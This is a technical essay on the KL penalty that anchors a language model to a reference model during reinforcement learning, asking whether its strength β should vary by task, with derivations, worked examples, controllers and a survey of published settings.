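# Should the strength of the anchor to the reference model depend on the task?

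## The reference model, the KL penalty and what its strength controls

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how the model responds to requests. In reinforcement learning, one of the main post-training methods, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, some procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt.

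Much of this training also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood before reinforcement learning began. This penalty, the anchor, grows as the policy's responses become less like the reference model's. Its weight is usually a single number, β, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.

### Where the reward comes from

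For tasks such as conversation or summarising, where quality is a matter of judgement, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring response by about 2.7.

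Other tasks allow a direct check, which gives a verifiable reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of check: comparing a response with a known answer, as in mathematics; running generated code, often against unit tests; and checking a constraint such as output format. A prompt's pass rate is the share of its sampled responses that pass.

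In both cases training optimises a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, the quality that the developer wants.

### Why developers keep a reference model

The anchor is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network to write melodies, then improved it with rewards for following rules of music theory. These rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, so the team kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, using rewards learned from human choices.

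Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. A reward model learns from text that the original model wrote, and its scores become unreliable once the policy writes something very different, so the penalty keeps the policy close enough for the scores to stay reliable. The penalty also preserves randomness in the output. In their style tasks, it was part of the task, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Lambert writes that excessive optimisation can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

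There would still be reason to use an anchor even if the reward were perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response. This follows from the objective, so a more accurate reward or a more thorough search would not prevent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that with a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that gives the same correct answer every time scores as well as one that keeps the full range of correct answers. The anchor breaks this tie in favour of the range that the reference model already had.

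The KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy reward only by limiting how far the policy can move, and it does not correct the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls it a last-resort hedge.

### What KL divergence measures

The anchor needs a measure of distance between two models, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x it is

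KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and the sum runs over every possible response y. In words: draw a response from the policy, work out how many times likelier the policy was to write it than the reference model, and take the logarithm. The average of that logarithm over many draws is the KL divergence. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

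To give a sense of scale, suppose the policy drops half of the reference model's responses, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions. Each remaining response is now twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy keeps only 1% of the responses by the same measure, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

The KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it penalizes the policy heavily for writing what the reference model would almost never write, but only lightly for no longer writing things that the reference model would. Training code cannot sum over every possible response, so it uses a KL estimator, a formula that approximates the divergence from sampled tokens.

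### The objective and its solution

Training with an anchor seeks the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the expected reward minus β times the distance from the reference model. The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The two terms merge into a single log-ratio, between π and the product π_ref · exp(r/β). That product does not sum to one, so divide it by its total, Z(x), to make it a proper distribution. The division adds a constant that the policy cannot influence. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when the two coincide. The best policy is therefore

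π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β makes the multipliers nearly equal, so the policy stays close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

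The formula gives the ideal policy, which a real training run may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal policy for a small model with a known reward. After two million training samples, their trained policy still earned clearly less reward than the ideal at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. Dymetman adds that a given network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution at all. The formula still shows which policy is ideal for a given β, and that is the first thing to know when comparing tasks.

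### A worked example with a pass-or-fail reward

Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and β is 0.5. The solution multiplies the probability of every passing response by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, and that of every failing response by exp(0), or 1. After rescaling, the odds of passing are about 7.4 times their original value, whatever that was. On a prompt that the reference model passes half the time, the odds go from 1 to about 7.4 and the pass rate rises from 50% to about 88%. On a prompt that it passes 1% of the time, the odds go from 1/99 to about 7.4/99 and the pass rate rises to only about 7%.

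The distance is also easy to compute. Two correct answers that stood at three to one in the reference model still stand at three to one afterwards, so all the movement lies in the split between passing and failing. Dymetman shows that the KL divergence then reduces to that between two biased coins. For a pass rate that moves from p to q it is

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]

This formula gives the following values. The last column shows the distance the solution approaches as β falls towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%.

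| Starting pass rate | Pass rate at β = 0.5 | KL divergence at β = 0.5 (nats) | KL divergence as β nears 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.08 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 45% | 0.41 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

One β therefore produces different distances on different prompts. At β = 0.5, the policy moves furthest on prompts it initially passes about 20% of the time. It moves little on prompts it nearly always passes, because there is hardly anything left to gain, and little on those it nearly always fails, because 7.4 times a tiny chance of passing is still small. With a much weaker anchor, the policy moves furthest on the hardest prompts.

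Dymetman also reverses the calculation to find the β that would produce a desired pass rate. To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23 and one that starts at 50% needs 0.45, while a model already at 90% should not move, which corresponds to an infinite β. Dymetman concludes that the target pass rate is a more meaningful setting than β, although using it requires estimating the starting pass rate first.

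### β has meaning only relative to the reward

In the solution, the reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so dividing β by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten. Suppose a developer marks the same pass-or-fail check out of 10 instead of out of 1 and leaves β at 0.5. The odds of passing become exp(20), or nearly 500 million, times what they were under the reference model, and the anchor has almost no effect. Raising β to 5 restores the original solution. Jaques and colleagues attached their constant to the reward instead, maximising E[r]/c − KL, where c plays the same role as β.

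By contrast, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect on the anchor. The extra factor cancels in the rescaling, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same. Only the spread between good and bad responses matters. Ziegler and colleagues controlled the spread by normalising their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the original model. Without some such convention, a reader learns very little from knowing that a run used β = 0.05, because two tasks with the same β but different reward scales have anchors of different strength.

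The choice of reference model also matters. Some developers reset the reference model by replacing it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the problem k times in a row, with a reset between rounds, gives the same solution as solving it once with β divided by k, because the multipliers accumulate. In its experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, so runs with the same theoretical solution can still differ in quality. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) goes further and anchors to whichever recent version of the policy generated the training data. The formula for the solution keeps its form, but β then controls the size of each step, and no term measures the total distance from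 the starting model.

### A price on distance and a limit on distance

Korbak and colleagues describe β as the amount of reward needed to justify a given departure from the reference model. Its units are reward per nat of KL divergence. At the optimum, the last small step away from the reference model adds exactly β of reward per nat, and a further step would add less reward than penalty.

The alternative is a KL budget, which limits the distance from the reference model and lets β adjust. For any limit that binds, some β leads to the same policy, because the penalty is the Lagrangian form of the constraint. But the matching β depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model. In the pass-or-fail example, a budget of 0.1 nats lets the policy raise its pass rate from 50% to about 72% on one prompt, where the matching β is about 1.06. On the prompt that starts at 1%, the same budget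 allows about 8%, and the matching β is about 0.46.

So the same β leads to different KL divergences on different tasks, and keeping the divergence equal requires a different β for each. Anyone who asks for "the same strength" on every task has to say which of the two should be the same. Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β in some experiments, and in others a feedback rule that adjusted β until the KL divergence reached a target. Their targets were averages over a whole task, so the divergence on individual prompts could still vary.

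### Where β enters in the common algorithms

Ziegler and colleagues optimised their objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. In their set-up, the reward for each response is its score minus β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. This works whether the score comes from a reward model or is a verifiable reward.

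Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is now common for tasks with verifiable rewards. PPO trains an additional network to estimate the reward the policy can expect, then compares each response's reward with that estimate. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also moves the KL term, which β multiplies, from the reward to the training loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, gives a reason for this move. A penalty on every token adds up over a response, which may discourage the policy from writing at length.

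Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward by a different amount on each prompt. Mroueh works out the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. On a prompt with a 50% pass rate, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap between passing and failing grows from 1 to 2. At a pass rate of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the gap grows to about 10. The same β is therefore a weaker anchor on the harder prompt at the first update. Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. The average pass rate rose from 21% to 37.5% over one pass through the data. Pass rates on individual questions moved towards the values the theory predicted but did not fully reach them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical error.

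Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, has no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It starts from the solution above and turns it around, so that the reward becomes a function of the policy: r = β · log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. People's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. This leaves a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of better and worse responses:

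−log σ( β · [ log-ratio of the better response − log-ratio of the worse one ] )

Each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In DPO, β multiplies the log-ratios, and the loss contains no explicit KL term. The smaller β is, the further the policy has to move from the reference model before the loss on a pair becomes small. So β still sets the strength of the anchor, but DPO controls the distance only through the pairs in its data set.

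### The question and four answers

A modern model trains on many kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, conversation, summarising and refusing harmful requests. These tasks differ in the source and scale of their rewards and in their starting pass rates. The question is whether one anchor strength should apply to all of them.

One answer is that the strength of the anchor should depend on the task. But a developer picks a single value for β, the strength of the KL penalty, and applies it to every prompt. The value is usually small. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, gives the example of open-instruct, a public training codebase with β fixed at 0.05.

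Others set β to zero. Lambert reports that the recipes for two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, include no penalty for diverging from a reference model, and that many recipes for reasoning models had already dropped it.

The third answer is to use one value per domain, for instance a strong anchor where a reward model scores style and a weak one where unit tests check code. In an early precedent, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and set KL targets of 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones.

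The last answer is to vary the strength within a task, by example or by token. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives each preference pair in DPO its own β.

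## The case for one strength across all tasks

If a developer limits how far the policy can move from the reference model on average across all prompts, and wants the most reward within that limit, the best choice is a single anchor strength β for every prompt. This is the strongest argument for one strength because it is based on optimality rather than convenience. It depends on three assumptions about the tasks, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

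### Why one limit gives one β

The developer maximises the expected reward, averaged over prompts, subject to

average over x of KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ≤ B

where B is the KL budget. As with a limit on a single prompt, some price per nat leads to the same policy. That price is a Lagrange multiplier, and a problem with one limit has one multiplier, which is β. Once β has a value, the problem falls apart into separate problems, one per prompt. Each has the solution π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, with the same β in all of them.

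No better solution exists, because the expected reward is linear in the policy and the KL divergence is convex. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) uses these two properties to prove the result for a single prompt, and both still hold after averaging over prompts.

Suppose that at the current settings, a little more distance from the reference model would add 3 units of reward per nat on programming prompts and 1 unit per nat on conversation. The developer can raise the total reward without changing the average distance by holding conversation slightly closer to the reference model and letting programming drift slightly further. Such trades stop raising the reward only when the rate is the same on every task, and that common rate is β.

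The result predates its use in language models. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots under a limit on the average KL divergence over all the states a robot visits, using a single multiplier for every state. They measured the divergence from the current policy, not from a frozen model. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) solves a recent version with two limits, one on the average KL divergence and one on a cost. It has two multipliers regardless of the number of states, and its solution meets the KL limit exactly.

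This argument depends on limiting the average divergence across prompts. With a separate limit for each prompt, as in the earlier example with a budget of 0.1 nats, each prompt needs its own β. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020), a robotics paper, limits the divergence in every state and so has a multiplier for every state. Separate limits make sense if the danger is local, for example if a reward model becomes unreliable on any prompt where the policy has moved too far from the reference. The average can be 5 nats even when a few prompts are at 50. The case for one β therefore needs a reason to limit the average divergence rather than the divergence on each prompt.

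### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose two tasks have equally many prompts, and the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed in each, with standard deviation 1 in the first task and 0.2 in the second. Multiplying a normal distribution with standard deviation s by exp(r/β) raises its mean by s²/β and leaves s unchanged. The KL divergence between the shifted and original distributions is s²/(2β²).

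With β = 1 in both tasks, the policy gains 1 point of reward on the first task and moves 0.5 nats from the reference model. On the second, it gains 0.04 points and moves 0.02 nats. The total is a gain of 1.04 points for 0.52 nats.

If the same 0.52 nats are split evenly, each task moves 0.26 nats. A task that moves K nats gains s·√(2K), so the first task gains 0.72 and the second 0.14, or about 0.87 together.

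| | Task 1 (s = 1) | Task 2 (s = 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One β: value of β | 1 | 1 | |
| One β: distance (nats) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| One β: gain in reward | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Even split: value of β | 1.39 | 0.28 | |
| Even split: distance (nats) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Even split: gain in reward | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

The single β yields about 20% more reward than an even split of the same total distance from the reference model. It moves the model 25 times as far on the first task as on the second, because the first task's responses differ more in reward and there is more to gain by choosing among them. With two tasks of this kind, the advantage over an even split cannot exceed about 41%, and it vanishes when the two tasks' rewards have equal standard deviations.

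### Three assumptions

The argument adds up rewards from different tasks and adds up distances from different tasks. Both sums need a justification.

First, a point of reward must have the same value in every task. Suppose the two tasks matter equally, and the second task's standard deviation is 0.2 only because its script scores out of 1 while the first task's scores out of 5. Measured in units of value, both tasks then have a standard deviation of 1, and the even split is best. That split requires coefficients of 1.39 and 0.28, which have the same five-to-one ratio as the scoring scales.

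Second, the proxy reward must be equally reliable in every domain. A unit test and a reward model for style may differ in reliability. If only half of each extra point of score in some domain reflects a real improvement, β should double in that domain.

Third, a nat of drift must do the same harm in every task. If a nat in the first task does four times as much harm as a nat in the second, for example by causing more forgetting, the first task's β rises from 1 to 4. Its gain then falls to 0.25 and its distance to 0.03 nats.

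All three corrections fit into one formula. For domain i, let a be the number of points of score that equal one unit of value, t the share of each extra point that is true reward, and c the relative cost of a nat. Maximising total value minus β times total cost gives each domain the coefficient

β_i = β · a · c / t

A single β for the whole system still serves as the exchange rate between value and harm, but the number in the training code now differs by domain. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reaches the same rule for dividing a fixed cost between several interventions on a language model. The best strength for each intervention is proportional to its effect divided by its cost. With equal costs, the paper's formula for the largest total effect also gives 1.04 for the two tasks above.

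This also shows that a developer can vary the anchor by task without changing β. If the developer normalises each task's rewards to a standard deviation of 1, as many training pipelines do in some form, and then applies β = 1.39 to both tasks, the result is the even split. That is an improvement if the second task's rewards had a small spread only because of the marking scale, but it wastes distance from the reference model if little was at stake in that task. The single-β argument cannot settle which of these is true, and a developer who combines a common β with normalised rewards has already taken a position on it.

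### Fewer runs and easier comparisons

Even a developer who doubts all three assumptions may prefer one β because finding several can take many more training runs. Testing five candidate values of a single β takes five runs. With a separate β for each of five domains, five candidates for each make 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations to test. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) manually tuned one coefficient over eight candidates between 0.0001 and 1.0. Using the same eight candidates in five domains would make 32,768 combinations.

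Instead of running the full grid, a developer could tune one domain at a time, which would take 25 runs. But this works only if the best value in one domain does not depend on what happens in the others, which is doubtful because all domains train the same weights. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, found that training on all environments at once gave stable gains across benchmarks, while training on a single environment often damaged other benchmarks beyond recovery. A β chosen in a single-domain run could easily be wrong for the mixed run the developer cares about.

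There is also some evidence that using one value of β for all tasks sacrifices little performance. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained models with three values of β and compared them on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8k (school mathematics) and AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions). The middle value, 0.03, scored best on all three after the third round of training. The larger value kept the policy too close to the reference model, and the smaller one gave less stable gains. This is limited support because the three benchmarks tested the same trained models, so the experiment does not show which value would have been best for training on mathematics alone or on conversation alone. The weight of an exploration bonus also changed whenever β did. Still, if the best values for different skills were far apart,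 the benchmarks would probably favor different values at least occasionally.

A common β also makes methods easier to compare. *PAIR* (2026) compares 16 ways of rewarding a model that uses tools over several turns, and changes only the reward between runs, keeping β at 0.01. If β were tuned separately for each method, a reader might wonder whether a better result came from β rather than the reward. Fixing β also gives experimenters one less setting to adjust in favour of the method they prefer.

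Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model when their random seeds differed. This made the runs hard to compare, so they used a KL target instead in some experiments.

### Fixing the distance and letting β follow

With a global KL target, the developer fixes the policy's average KL from the reference model instead of fixing β. A feedback rule, called a controller, raises β when the policy is too far from the reference and lowers it when the policy is too close. β can change during training, but at any moment it is the same for every prompt. If the controller settles, β is the multiplier that solves the average-KL problem above.

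Abdolmaleki and colleagues set a fixed limit on the distance from the reference because the arbitrary scale of the reward makes a good penalty weight hard to guess. They could then use the same optimisation settings across a wide range of simulated control tasks.

The controller of Ziegler and colleagues works in three steps:

1. Measure the current KL divergence and compute its relative error, (KL − target)/target.
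2. Clip the error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β starts at 0.1 and four successive measurements are 9.0, 8.0, 6.6 and 5.7 nats. (These readings are invented, and a real policy would respond more slowly.)

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | β multiplied by | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 1.02 | 0.1020 |
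| 8.0 | +0.33 | +0.20 | 1.02 | 0.1040 |
| 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 1.01 | 0.1051 |
| 5.7 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.995 | 0.1046 |

Because of the clipping, one bad measurement can change β by at most 2%. Doubling β takes 35 updates at the maximum rate. That is slow, but the runs on style tasks had about 1,950 batches (two million samples in batches of 1,024), so β had time to settle. Later libraries write the gain of 0.1 differently. In OpenDILab's *kl controller*, the gain is the number of steps since the last update divided by a setting called the horizon, so 1,000 steps with a horizon of 10,000 give the same 0.1.

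*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, describes a forerunner of this idea. One variant of the algorithm halves β when the measured divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it when the divergence exceeds 1.5 times the target. This divergence is between the policy before and after an update, so the rule controls the size of each step, not the total drift. In the paper's experiments, this variant did worse than clipping the update, which became the standard version of PPO.

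Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why such rules can be unstable. They trained simulated robots under a limit on accumulated cost, with a multiplier that rises while the cost exceeds the limit. Engineers call this integral control, because the multiplier accumulates past errors. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, so it peaks when it should already be falling, and the cost then drops too far below the limit. Stooke and colleagues added one term proportional to the current error and another proportional to its rate of change, which together with the integral term make a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. The oscillations shrank and the robots broke the limit much less. Ziegler and colleagues call their own rule a proportional controller, but each correction multiplies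 a β that already includes all the earlier corrections, so their rule also accumulates errors and can oscillate in the same way.

Controllers of both kinds are still in use. *Pixelis* (2026), on a model that reasons about images, applies a PID controller with a target of 0.15 per token, and the same gains worked for two different training procedures. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trains small Llama models on scientific argumentation, uses a coarser rule that multiplies or divides β by 1.5 whenever the divergence is more than 20% from a target of 0.03, but keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. At either limit, the rule can no longer enforce the target, and the anchor acts as a penalty with a fixed coefficient again. *ARES* (2025) treats the KL penalty as a budget for how long a model reasons, and adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the measured divergence.

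A global target does make the training on each task depend on the other tasks. In the two-task example, β = 1 gives an average distance of 0.26 nats. If we add a third task whose rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the controller has to raise β to about 1.8 to keep the same average. The first task's gain then drops from 1 to 0.56, although nothing about that task has changed. If all three assumptions hold, this is the right response, because the same distance now produces a larger gain on the new task. But if the new task's rewards vary more only because they are marked on a wider scale, the controller has weakened the training on the first task for no reason.

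### Why recent recipes went back to a constant

Lambert describes how practice moved from these controllers back to a small constant β, or to no KL term at all. TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, once included a version of Ziegler's controller but deleted it in a later rewrite. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* still lists a KL target and a horizon among that library's settings, so such a controller is still available, but it is no longer the usual starting point.

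One likely reason is that a controller replaces one setting with several. The controller in *Pixelis* needs a target, three gains, upper and lower limits on β, a cap on the accumulated error, a warm-up period and a smoothing constant. The target is no easier to choose than β when nobody knows in advance how far a good policy has to move from the reference model.

Controllers that adapt β during training can also harm a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter model using PPO with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. Midway through, the reward began to fall. The policy had moved far from its starting point, and the KL term had grown so large that it dominated the reward. This result comes from one seed on a small model, in a paper that proposes a rival to PPO, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

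The change in rewards probably mattered more than either problem. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and a developer who needs only a light anchor gains little from controlling it precisely. Practitioners still watch the KL during training, because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. Lambert also observes that researchers added most other regularisation techniques to stabilise one set-up and dropped them in the next generation. The adaptive controller fits that pattern fairly well.

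### The values in current use

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the penalty the most popular form of regularisation when rewards come from human preferences. Published coefficients mostly lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and a recipe typically gives one value per run.

At the upper end, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on a family of open models, reports PPO runs with verifiable rewards at an anchor strength of 0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the team used 0.1 in the first and final runs and 0.03 in the second. These values vary by model and run, not by task. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to the company's training service, describes 0.01 as light, 0.05 as a good starting point and 0.1 or more as strong enough that it may slow reward growth. *PAIR* also reports visibly slower learning at 0.1 and above. The documentation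 for swift, another training library, gives 0.05 as the default for PPO.

Many runs use a much smaller coefficient. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 0.001 in its first stage of reinforcement learning. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty covered only the drift since the last replacement. verl's *Config Explanation*, which documents a popular open training framework, lists the same 0.001 for GRPO. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) also used a fixed 0.001, but with a learned reward model and human preference data rather than verifiable rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared 0.001 with zero when training against a reward model, and recommends adding the KL term if such training collapses early.

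Since reward scales differ, these numbers can't be used to rank the recipes by how tightly they hold the policy. DPO is an extreme case. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) both give β = 5, a hundred times the 0.05 typical of PPO. But they use a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by response length, so for a 500-token response, the weight on the total log-ratio is 5/500, or 0.01.

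*Olmo 3* kept β at 5 for all three models whose settings it lists, and varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs instead. Performance rose up to a point and then declined, and that point depended on the task, so the best amount of optimisation differed between tasks even with the same β. Adjusting the amount of training for each model as a whole, as *Olmo 3* did, takes less work than setting a β for each task, but it cannot give each task its own best stopping point.

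A few researchers do change β with the kind of reward. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains models to give consistent answers to reworded questions. It sets β to zero when there are known answers to check against and to 0.05 when there aren't, since the model could otherwise earn full reward by giving the same trivial or wrong answer to every rewording.

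Zero is also becoming the usual strength. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists it as the default for GRPO, although Hugging Face also publishes an example configuration for reasoning models that uses 0.001. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), five separate training runs on software engineering, constraints, tool use, charts and documents shape the reward differently, but none has a KL term.

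## The case for removing the penalty

When β is zero, training optimizes only the reward, and the developer needs no reference model. Most teams that train this way use verifiable rewards. They argue that a check against a known answer is hard to fool, so training needs less protection from a faulty reward. They also argue that the anchor slows a policy that has to discover ways of reasoning the reference model rarely used, and that a second model takes too much memory and computing time for the benefit it brings.

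At two bytes per parameter, a frozen reference copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB, and it has to process every sampled response to supply the log-ratios. The copy still uses much less memory than the model in training, which also needs gradients and optimiser state.

### The reports and their reasons

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty. Preference training aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move very far, so the team considered the penalty unnecessary. They also used a rule-based reward, 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. The full recipe scored 50 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 30 for plain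 GRPO on the same base model. The paper breaks down this gain by technique but doesn't include removing the penalty, so the result doesn't show that removing it helped.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, makes much the same argument, that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty. The team also found the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model "unjustified".

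If the policy moves far from the reference model despite the penalty, that alone is a weak argument for removing the penalty. It means the penalty is too light to hold the policy close, so removing it should change little except hardware costs. But a penalty that light can't be slowing learning either. To show that the penalty slows learning, someone has to run the same training with and without it.

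Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the KL penalty in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using PPO with a KL term in the loss, a KL term in the reward, or neither. The run with neither had the best average score across two mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Its responses also grew longer, which the team took as a sign of healthy training. Leaving out the KL loss also worked better in a separate test on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model. The team adds that removing the penalty leaves fewer settings to tune.

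Two other comparisons used a coefficient of 0.001. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors, and tried the penalty because the model had begun to produce nonsensical and repetitive text. The reward then levelled off, and strict limits on gradient size stabilized the training instead. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two stages, with the original model as the reference throughout. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until the KL divergence was close to zero, and the AIME 2024 score improved little from then on.

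Even a coefficient of 0.001 can do this, because the divergence adds up over every token. In the pass-or-fail example, taking a prompt from a 1% pass rate to 100% requires 4.6 nats, which incurs a penalty of less than 0.005 for a gain of almost 1. But 4.6 nats is the smallest distance that achieves the change, and a real policy also alters its phrasing, layout and length. If the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token (an invented figure) over a response of 8,000 tokens, it totals 400 nats and the penalty is 0.4, which is not negligible next to a reward of 1.

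In 2025 practice was still mixed. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes some form of KL penalty in both REINFORCE++, another common algorithm, and the method Kimi's developers used at the time. By 2026 developers could omit the penalty with little explanation. Lambert quotes the GLM-5 report's reason for omitting it, "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Q&A 3*, a later session of the same course, he notes that the Kimi K3 report does not mention KL in its reinforcement learning objective. He cites no ablation from either report, so they are evidence of what leading developers do but provide little evidence of how much they gain from it.

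### The trade-off in terminal agents

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a less one-sided result in *TMAX*. They trained small models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. The model runs commands and reads their output over many turns, and a script then checks the final state. The main model was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Each batch held 8 tasks with 32 attempts at each, and an attempt could use up to 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens.

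Training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe, but reward was lower overall than in runs without it. The final recipe sets β to zero. The paper describes this comparison in one sentence, without giving the penalty's β value, reward curves or the number of runs. Lambert, one of its authors, repeats the finding in the lecture without adding figures, so the size of the trade-off is not on record.

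With β at zero and several other stabilising measures, the model's score rose from 49.4 to 65.6 on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, and from 20.5 to 29.6 on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ivison and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that scored best on Lite. This method favours a run without a penalty, because a run that climbs high and then collapses still leaves a good checkpoint behind, and a milder collapse helps little if the peak is lower. A developer who wants to keep training for thousands of steps would value stability more, and Ivison and colleagues expect that longer runs would produce much better models.

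### Drift from the sampler

Ivison and colleagues traced much of the instability to a different distance, the one between the policy and the sampler, which is the copy of the policy that generated the training responses. The sampler usually runs in a separate inference engine built to generate text quickly, while a training engine computes the updates.

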